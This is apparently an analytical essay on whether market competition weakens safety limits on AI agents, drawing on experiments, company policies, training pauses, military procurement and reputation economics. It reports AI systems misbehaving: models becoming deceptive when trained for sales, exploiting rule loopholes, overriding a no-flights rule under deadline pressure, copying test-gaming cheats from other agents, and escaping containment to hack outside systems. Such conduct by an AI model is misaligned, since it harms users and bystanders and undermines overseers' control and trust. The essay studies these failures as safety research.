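| Social media, Llama | Winning versions and comments | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The rise in social media disinformation is more serious, at about three more misleading posts in every hundred. But on the same task, Llama won more readers while spreading less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra sales.

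Real people confirmed part of the commercial gain, preferring the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The harm was less consistent than the gain when El and Zou repeated the training with simulated readers defined by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. The models again won more often, and false product claims and populist rhetoric rose again, but on average election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

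The experiment compares trained models with untrained ones, so it can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of training models to please readers. A writer with no rivals might also learn to exaggerate to please the same readers. The experiment does show that a developer could unintentionally weaken a model's restraint just by rewarding it for sales. An agent's impact penalty could be weakened in the same way if a developer trained the agent further on commercial results and left the penalty out of that training.

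### Heavier penalties and loopholes

El and Zou's training penalized models for misleading people only when doing so lost them readers. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether heavier penalties change what a model learns. They built 72 simulated settings, each with its own rules and scoring system. For 32 of these, they used real rules with known loopholes and left out the amendments that later closed the loopholes. A language model wrote plans to get a high score, a second model estimated the results, and training made the first model more likely to write plans like those that scored best. When a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it and continued.

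The model found the weaknesses behind about 61% of the real amendments without being told to look for loopholes. In one setting, it had to get a traveler to a destination as cheaply as possible under an airline's conditions. It proposed buying a ticket to a more distant city, getting off at the stopover, and bringing only carry-on luggage so that no bag would travel on to the final stop. It also advised leaving the traveler's frequent-flyer account off the booking. Nine of the ten amendments in that setting applied to this plan.

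The researchers then multiplied all the penalties in the scoring by a number between 0 and 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. The model still found most of the known loopholes when the penalties were 20 times their original weight.

In Turner's theory, by contrast, an impact penalty 20 times as heavy should make an agent much more timid. The difference is probably due to what the penalty covers. These settings penalized particular violations, so an agent could use a loophole to get the benefit without being penalized, however large the penalty was. A general impact measure should leave fewer loopholes, unless an operator defines impact narrowly.

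The training method may also have weakened the heavier penalties. It ranked each plan against others the model had written for the same setting, and gave a further bonus for beating the best earlier score. A heavier penalty could therefore change which plan ranked first, but couldn't make every plan count as a bad example. Markets can work similarly, because customers still choose among the available agents even if all of them become more expensive to run safely.

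No firms competed for customers in this experiment, and a language model estimated the consequences of every plan. Liu and colleagues treat their results as evidence of how the problem arises, not as a measure of real economic damage. The results show that giving an impact penalty a large weight does not guarantee caution when the penalty does not measure the harm.

### Deadlines and blocked paths

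Competition often affects an agent through a tight deadline or a small budget, even if the agent knows nothing about its operator's rivals. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave language-model agents tasks in which following a rule conflicted with the goal. In one, an agent had to get a user to Tokyo by nine in the morning but was not allowed to book flights. When it found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, it decided that the urgency justified a flight "as an exception". When the task had the same obstacle but did not emphasize urgency, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route was available.

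GPT-4o followed 71.1% of the rules that applied to it under low pressure and 54.5% under high pressure, while its success rate rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also followed fewer rules under high pressure, dropping from 69.2% to 46.8%, but its success rate fell from 66.3% to 58.5%. In the basic version of the test, all five models followed fewer rules under pressure, but only two completed more tasks. Breaking rules under pressure therefore doesn't reliably help an agent complete more tasks.

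The success measure favors rule-breaking in one respect, because an agent that reaches its goal by breaking a rule counts as successful. If the goal is impossible within the rules, a justified refusal also counts as success.

Asking GPT-4o to criticize its own plan did not help, and it still followed only 52.9% of the rules under pressure. Jiang and Tang had more success by keeping signs of urgency and difficulty away from the part of the system that made the plan. This reduced the fall in Gemini's rule-following from 22 percentage points to about 13, but helped GPT-4o only a little.

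The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. The limits were also written instructions, which an agent can decide to override. A sandbox without network access would have prevented the flight booking whatever the agent decided, and a penalty in the agent's objective would have counted against the booking. The experiment therefore suggests that written rules are the weakest substitute for an impact penalty when time is short. Stronger limits shift the pressure from the agent to the operator, who can still open the sandbox or raise *R* when a deadline approaches.

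### Cheating that spreads between agents

Restraint can also weaken because agents see others succeed without it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code designed to pass it. The instructions forbade cheating, and only 7% of agents working alone cheated.

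Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When the record contained just one accepted cheat instead of none, cheating rose from 17% to 58% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and from 44% to 96% for its GPT-5.6 Luna.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 Luna agents and planted in each one agent that always cheated. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

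None of these agents lost customers or went out of business, so the cheating spread through imitation rather than market selection. The agents copied one another without any decision by an operator. Even if a firm's instructions set strict limits, its agents could start ignoring them after working alongside a partner's less careful agents.

Cheating spread even when it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works partly as permission and partly as a demonstration of how to pass the test, so agents can still learn the method from a cheat that was rejected.

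Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated even after a warning.

The effect also disappeared in some conditions. On a second problem in the same networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any experiment, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for every Claude model, because Vaid cites a study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. But Opus 5.5's results show that a model can resist an influence that changes nearly every other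 agent's behavior, and that a developer's choices may decide whether it does.

Across these experiments, the size of the effect seems to depend on whether honest work could succeed. Restraint fell sharply among Vaid's agents, which could not pass the faulty test honestly, and among Jiang and Tang's agents, which often faced rules that blocked the goal. In the sales experiment, a truthful pitch could still win customers, and false claims rose by only a fraction of a percentage point. If the same is true of impact penalties, competition should put little pressure on a penalty that makes an agent somewhat slower, and a great deal on one that rules out the only plan that works. The comparison is rough, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

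### Selection between agents

Most of the AI experiments did not test selection between agents. El and Zou selected among messages written by a single model, and Liu and colleagues selected among plans in the same way, much as a developer does in training. Jiang and Tang tested individual agents under pressure. Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market came closer to testing selection between firms, but the habit that disappeared there, writing out calculations, is only loosely related to caution about side effects.

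Domingos and Han added a computer model of selection to their experiment with human players. It contained four strategies. One was always careful and one always cut corners. The other two copied the rival's last move, but one of them began carefully and the other began by cutting corners. When a player with strategy *B* compared itself with a player using strategy *A*, it switched to *A* with probability

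*1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B)))*

Here *f_A* and *f_B* are the average payoffs of the two strategies, *e* is about 2.718, and β (beta) is the strength of selection. If *A* earns 50 units more than *B*, the switch is practically certain when β is 2 and has a probability of 62% when β is 0.01.

With strong selection, the result depended on the risk to the winner. At a maximum risk of 10%, the strategy that always cut corners became the most common. At 60%, the most common strategy began by cutting corners and then copied the rival. At 90%, it began carefully and then copied the rival. Selection in this model therefore favored restraint once cutting corners was dangerous enough to the winner. The model didn't include harm to anyone outside the race, so it can't show what happens when other people bear the damage.

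But the strong version of selection didn't match the human players well. The model fitted their choices best with β at 0.01 and frequent random changes of strategy. The participants' behavior was much more mixed than the model predicts for a population under strong selection. Many cut corners even when the maximum risk was 90%, and many others were careful when it was only 10%. This fit doesn't measure how strongly a real market selects, because each person played only one race and nobody replaced the players who did badly.

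## What users, developers and states have done with limits on AI

The argument's third premise is that operators are free to choose how strict an agent's limits are, or to set none. Users, companies and governments have tested this premise in practice by choosing whether to keep or drop permission prompts, safety policies, pauses in training and terms of use. None of these limits was a formal impact penalty, so these choices mostly show how much inconvenience and delay people accept for the sake of restraint.

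### Permission prompts on a coding agent

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for the user's approval by default before many actions. Users could switch the prompts off for one kind of command or for everything. In early figures from Anthropic, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They seem to have switched from approving each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. This works well for mistakes the user can undo, but an interruption comes too late for a message the agent has already sent.

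By mid-2026 many users hardly looked at permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

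The 97% approval rate is weak evidence that users are careless, because most commands are routine and even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they review decisions they think matter.

A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though nothing dangerous ran. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

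Suppose a programmer answers 100 prompts a day, 230 days a year, and spends 10 seconds on each. That takes about 64 hours a year. Suppose also that the agent attempts one destructive command a year, which would lose the programmer eight hours of work, and that the programmer catches 13.6% of such commands. The prompts then save about one hour a year on average. They would save as much time as they take only if the accident lost the programmer about 470 hours, or 59 working days. So a programmer who switches the prompts off may be making a sensible choice, even if they care a good deal about accidents.

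### An automatic check in place of prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced that most Claude apps would follow. The check reviews the agent's actions in the user's place and is meant to stop those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It resembles a block on irreversible actions, one of the practical substitutes for an impact penalty. In one case inside Anthropic, the check caught an agent's commands before they ran. The agent had tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of running software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips.

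Anthropic gave the check the same dangerous commands that it had shown to the testers. The check stopped 89% of them.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

If Anthropic had kept the prompts as well as the check, the testers would have stopped only six more commands out of 1,053.

The check uses a little extra computing for each action, and Anthropic stopped charging users on these plans for it. Anthropic therefore pays this part of the alignment tax, and users have less reason to switch the check off. Business customers who adopted the check shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes).

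One reading of these figures is that people drop limits that inconvenience them. A quarter of sessions began with no checks at all, though these users were not at risk of losing a market to a rival. If users give up protection just to save a few seconds, firms under pressure from competitors may give up much more.

Users may instead have been rejecting a bad limit, and one that interrupts them less has survived. The payroll company Gusto adopted the automatic check because constant prompts were pushing its engineers toward bypassing permission checks entirely. Since mid-May, the check has blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, so it does restrict the agents. Garner Health, a health-care company, made it the default for all 550 employees. Firms can also fix the setting centrally, so that a user facing a deadline can't change it.

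Both readings imply that a limit lasts if it has few drawbacks for whoever can switch it off. An impact penalty doesn't need anyone's attention either, but one strict enough to rule out the plan the user wants would still have a serious drawback.

All these figures come from the company that sells the product. The 25% is especially hard to interpret because the adopters chose the new mode themselves. Teams that already produce more code, or whose work is more routine, may have been more willing to adopt it. Even if the check caused the whole increase, pull requests are not finished products, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that releases grew much less than coding activity.

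Anthropic's comparison of real sessions has a similar weakness. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users may pick manual approval for their riskiest work, and Anthropic still recommends that people manually review important changes to the systems their customers depend on. Manual sessions could therefore look more harmful because more was at stake in them. The study with hired testers avoids this problem, since people and the check judged the same commands. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when their own files are at risk.

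The check also mainly protects the user and the user's employer, so these figures are weak evidence of whether anyone would keep a limit that mainly protects others.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers also set limits, often in published policies that state which safeguards they will have in place before they train or release more dangerous models. These policies are voluntary, and each company can change its own.

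OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, requires safeguards even during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. The revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one company's looser safeguards could justify loosening another's.

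The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or handle it through its rules for developing and using models. Mass persuasion is among the dangers in such frameworks that most resemble gradual disempowerment, because it affects many people at once and leaves no obvious victim.

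Anthropic's policy changed more. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped this pledge on February 24, 2026, when it published a complete rewrite of the policy. It now separates its own plans, which don't depend on what others do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if others don't.

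Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. For example, RAND had concluded that the highest level of security against model theft was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

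Anthropic also gave competition as a reason. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. Firstpost quoted a company statement to Business Insider that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

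The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the difficulty as a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew its pledge because it expected future pressure, before any pause had made it fall behind. That fits the faster process in which managers loosen limits because of what they expect rivals to do, whereas selection through lost customers can't explain it.

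Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It reported that it had introduced its protections against biological and chemical weapons on its own and at reasonable cost, and in its new policy it promises to maintain or improve them. It gave up an open-ended promise to bear costs that might be very large. Claude Code's users did much the same when they dropped slow prompts, and many now have a quick automatic check.

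Some of the new policy's commitments depend on competitors. These concern models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
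| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

In the second row, Anthropic acts like a firm in an assurance game. The condition is hard to meet because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every close competitor. If there are four, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to supply such evidence, the chance that all four can is only about 41%. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The argument from competition concerns the last row, where the company keeps its freedom to decide.

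Some other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic must now publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside experts must review them in certain circumstances. A later revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to approve the reviewers. These rules make it easier for others to see what Anthropic does, but they don't require the company to slow down.

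Developers have also loosened limits for reasons unrelated to rivals. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand, the same month it put that standard into force. Anthropic said it did this because the dangers in question didn't depend on such people stealing a model. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company makes a change like this to correct an error or to make the standard easier to meet.

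The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders regard the February rewrite of the policy as a broken commitment, and that some no longer trust developers' safety promises at all. If rivals also stop trusting these promises, they have less reason to stay careful in an assurance game.

### The training pauses of 2026

A few months after the rewrite, developers began to accept delays that no law required. In June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), an Anthropic manager called the release "deliberately more conservative". In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its unreleased models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7 OpenAI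 slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking.

On August 18 OpenAI went further. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for the latest models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also monitored its models more closely and isolated more of its experiments from the internet, which it said had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

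OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. This does not clearly contradict Jan Leike's earlier view that a performance tax of even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because he was concerned about products that cost more to run than a rival's. OpenAI's estimate was for work inside the company, and customers notice the monitoring of that work only if it delays the next model or raises its price.

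Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). It had also moved about 150 engineers from product work to security, starting in April.

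OpenAI stopped again in September after an internal research model found a gap in the controls meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided to abandon that training run and start over.

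OpenAI paused frontier AI training from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It had barred its models from the internet during this training by the time BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart. The company can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) had also proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any such training run before continuing it.

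These pauses are evidence against a strong version of the third premise, that developers always loosen limits when they can. Two leading rivals tightened their limits within weeks of each other, even though this set them back and both were reportedly preparing to go public. OpenAI also kept its new barrier to the internet after the pause ended, which limits agents much as a sandbox does.

Still, the circumstances made restraint unusually attractive. The incidents were public and had identifiable victims, and by September the Hugging Face attack had led to a Senate investigation. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Gradual disempowerment would not create this kind of pressure for restraint.

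The pauses were also short. If a two-week pause delays all of a company's growth by two weeks while its rivals keep growing by 10% a quarter, the company ends up only about 1.5% smaller relative to them. The loss could be much larger if customers switched to a better model in the meantime, but OpenAI had less to lose from a late product because it had more demand than it could serve. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power.

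Each company could also see its rival slowing down. Nolan describes them as competing to look most careful about safety without slowing so much that customers left for a more capable model. Public pauses let rivals match each other's restraint, as players often did in Domingos and Han's experiment.

Both companies wanted something firmer and endorsed an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though public support for slowing down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify, rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". His criticism fits Anthropic's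 position, since the company has kept the option to pause but no longer promises to use it when a careless rival is close.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy

States are operators too, and an army has stronger reasons than most firms to fear falling behind. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth of the US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy in a memo to senior commanders and officials. In it, he stated the argument's second premise as government policy, writing that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

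The orders that followed leave suppliers little room to keep limits on their models. Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to add a standard clause permitting any lawful use to contracts for AI services. He also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for buying them. A developer that wanted to start with a heavily restricted agent and loosen the restrictions slowly, as Turner recommends, would struggle to meet the 30-day deadline.

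The memo also makes AI systems compete for funding within the department. Officials are to rank many of its AI projects by speed and impact and report on them every month. They are then to fund or retire AI systems based mainly on how much people use them and how much they contribute to missions. None of the measures Hegseth named counts accidents or unwanted side effects. If an agent with an impact penalty contributed a little less to each mission, it would lose funding even if it prevented serious mistakes, unless those mistakes showed up in the mission results.

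The memo keeps legal limits in place. A new board can waive only requirements not set by statute, and the contract clause covers only lawful uses. The strategy is therefore aimed much more at voluntary restraint than at restraint required by law. It orders the armed forces to move fast, but doesn't show how quickly they did so or what limits individual units kept on their agents.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

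Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a security threat.

The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic requested a rehearing on October 13, according to The Next Web in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November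 2026).

Anthropic's terms would have ruled out certain uses, whereas an impact penalty affects how an agent does a job that its operator has approved. An army that rejects any ban on autonomous weapons might still welcome an agent that avoids accidentally deleting its maps. So the case is weak evidence of how military buyers would regard a penalty that prevented accidents with little loss of performance.

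It says more about whether a developer can protect a limit by refusing to sell the product without it. Here the buyer was a government, which could do more than take its business elsewhere. It could also penalize the seller, and other developers can see what a refusal may cost them. (Whether the dispute won Anthropic goodwill among other customers is a separate question.)

The appeals court's reasoning may apply to more than terms of use. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A developer that trains an impact penalty into a model exercises this kind of influence, and the buyer can't easily inspect or remove the penalty. A military buyer might therefore trust a penalty built in by the developer less than one whose *R* the buyer could set itself.

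### China

Whether military AI must be a race depends on what rivals do, and the main rival of the United States is China. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*, an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. That month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Public statements like these are easy to make, and they don't show that Chinese companies or the Chinese army run more cautious agents. But if the contest is an assurance game, they give the United States a little more reason to expect restraint from China.

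Chinese developers also make it easier for operators everywhere to drop limits, because they release the best models with downloadable weights. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and someone who has them can retrain the model and run it without the developer's outer safeguards. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the strongest of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. An operator who finds a closed developer's limits too strict can therefore avoid them by using a model about three months behind and taking on the trouble of running it. If an impact penalty were less of a handicap than those drawbacks, the operator would have little reason to switch.

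## Whether customers reward cautious agents

The argument's fourth premise is that nothing else rewards caution enough to make up for lost performance. Customers could make this premise false by preferring agents that do less damage. They will prefer such agents only if they can tell cautious agents from reckless ones, are harmed by the reckless ones themselves, and mind the harm enough to pay more or change sellers.

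### When buyers can't tell agents apart

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explained how bad products can drive out good ones. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon (American slang for a bad car), but a buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find this price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, and the price falls with it.

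In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average quality of those cars is 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75. At any other price, buyers also value the cars on offer at less than the price, so no cars are sold.

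Sellers of AI agents can also choose how good their product is. Suppose a careful agent is worth 100 a quarter to a customer and costs its seller 80, while a reckless one is worth 70, after allowing for accidents, and costs 60. If half the agents are careful, customers who can't tell them apart will pay up to 85. A careful seller then earns 5 and a reckless one earns 25, so every seller has reason to raise the impact allowance *R*. Once fewer than a third of agents are careful, the price drops below 80 and careful sellers lose money.

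Customers can learn from experience how cautious an agent is, but only slowly, since even with GPT-5.6 Sol most operators would see no accident in a thousand tasks. They can't learn about some kinds of caution this way at all. A customer may eventually notice that an agent never deletes the wrong file, but will probably never learn that it passed up a chance to gather computing power. In this respect the agent is what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it.

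### Reputation as a bond

Akerlof listed several remedies, including guarantees, licensing and brand names. Brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest without the courts. In their model, a seller can secretly supply worse quality than it promised, but every customer finds out by the next period and stops trusting it. The seller stays honest if its expected profits from future sales are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

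Even when news of cheating spreads this well, sellers in a perfectly competitive market may cheat. The price only just covers the cost of good quality, so a seller who cheats has no future profits to lose. Sellers have a reason to stay honest only if customers pay a premium above that cost, which a seller would lose by cheating.

Suppose a seller with a reputation for careful agents earns 5 a quarter from each customer and could earn 25 by secretly raising *R*. At an interest rate of 2% a quarter, earning 5 forever is worth 250 today, while one quarter of cheating is worth about 25, so the seller stays careful. If competition pushed the price down to 80, however, careful work would earn nothing and cheating would earn 20. Fierce price competition therefore threatens an impact penalty in a second way, by shrinking the profits that give a seller reason to protect its reputation.

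Slow detection has a similar effect. If customers took three years to notice, a firm that cheated in this example would collect about 264, more than the 250 from staying careful. Klein and Leffler note that the premium must be larger when customers forget, don't talk to one another or are new to the market. No premium prevents cheating if everyone knows when a firm will close. Customers will expect the firm to cheat in its last period, so it has no reason to protect its reputation in the period before and will cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

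They also treat spending that a firm can't recover, such as the cost of advertising or a logo, as collateral. An AI developer's brand is collateral of this kind. Its chips are weaker collateral because the developer can rent them to somebody else if its customers leave.

### Audits, certificates and accident records

A public record of accidents would help customers identify reckless sellers sooner. At the rates OpenAI measured in its simulations, such a record would show about 190 destructive actions per million tasks for Sol and 30 for its predecessor. Few customers could notice that difference on their own. But sellers have little reason to publish these figures if their rivals keep theirs private.

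Standard tests can also reveal differences that ordinary use hides. On the office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, two models reached about the same share of goals, but one made three times as many unauthorized changes as the other. If buyers saw both measures, the seller of the more careful model could charge more for it.

An auditor could check *R* and the definition of impact directly, but an operator can change these settings afterward. An audit stays valid longer if the developer has trained the penalty into the model, because one inspection then covers every unmodified copy. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers how an organization runs its AI work, not how much its agents disturb their surroundings.

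### Damage to customers and damage to others

Customers punish a firm much more for harming them than for harming strangers. Armour, Mayer and Polo's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, published on VoxEU, summarizes their study of British firms that regulators penalized between 2001 and 2011. The regulators announced nothing until they had set the penalty, so investors learned about the misconduct and the penalty on the same day. On average, share prices fell nine times as much as the penalties alone would justify. All of the extra loss came from cases where a firm had wronged its own customers or investors. When the victims didn't trade with the firm, the announcement had no effect on the share price.

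Environmental damage follows the same pattern. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that American firms lost market value after breaking environmental laws, but the losses were only about as large as the legal penalties. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant loss of reputation on average.

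Share prices reflect what investors expect, which may differ from what customers do. Some people also pay to avoid harming strangers, as many buyers did in the laboratory market of Bartling, Weber and Yao. Still, the studies suggest that trust will protect a client's database far better than it protects the people who receive an agent's mistaken emails. It should do almost nothing to protect people from gradual disempowerment, because no particular customer is the victim.

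The same safeguard can protect both customers and bystanders. A car that brakes in time protects its passenger and the cyclist in front of it, even if only the passenger pays.

### Cruise's crash

Driverless cars make a good test because their makers deliberately limit where and how they drive, and their accidents are hard to hide. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

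California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The agency said Cruise had not at first shown it the video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

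Riders had little chance to desert Cruise, because the regulator took its cars off the road first. The case is therefore better evidence that regulators and owners punish accidents than that customers do, although people often tell it as a story about a reckless company that lost the public's trust. It also complicates the idea of caution, since the car was following a safety routine when it pulled over after the collision. The car needed to assess what had happened more accurately, and a stronger impact penalty would not have enabled it to do so.

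### Waymo's growth

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, expanded more slowly and is now far larger than Cruise ever was. Oh, in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, and the forecasting company FutureSearch give its public figures:

| Date | Paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 |
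| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "Over half a million" |

Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reported more than 14 million trips that year, over three times as many as in 2024, and said the company was on course for a million a week by the end of 2026. The November figure suggests it will fall well short. Waymo has kept expanding, however. It was open in 14 cities by September, though it let new users in gradually (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

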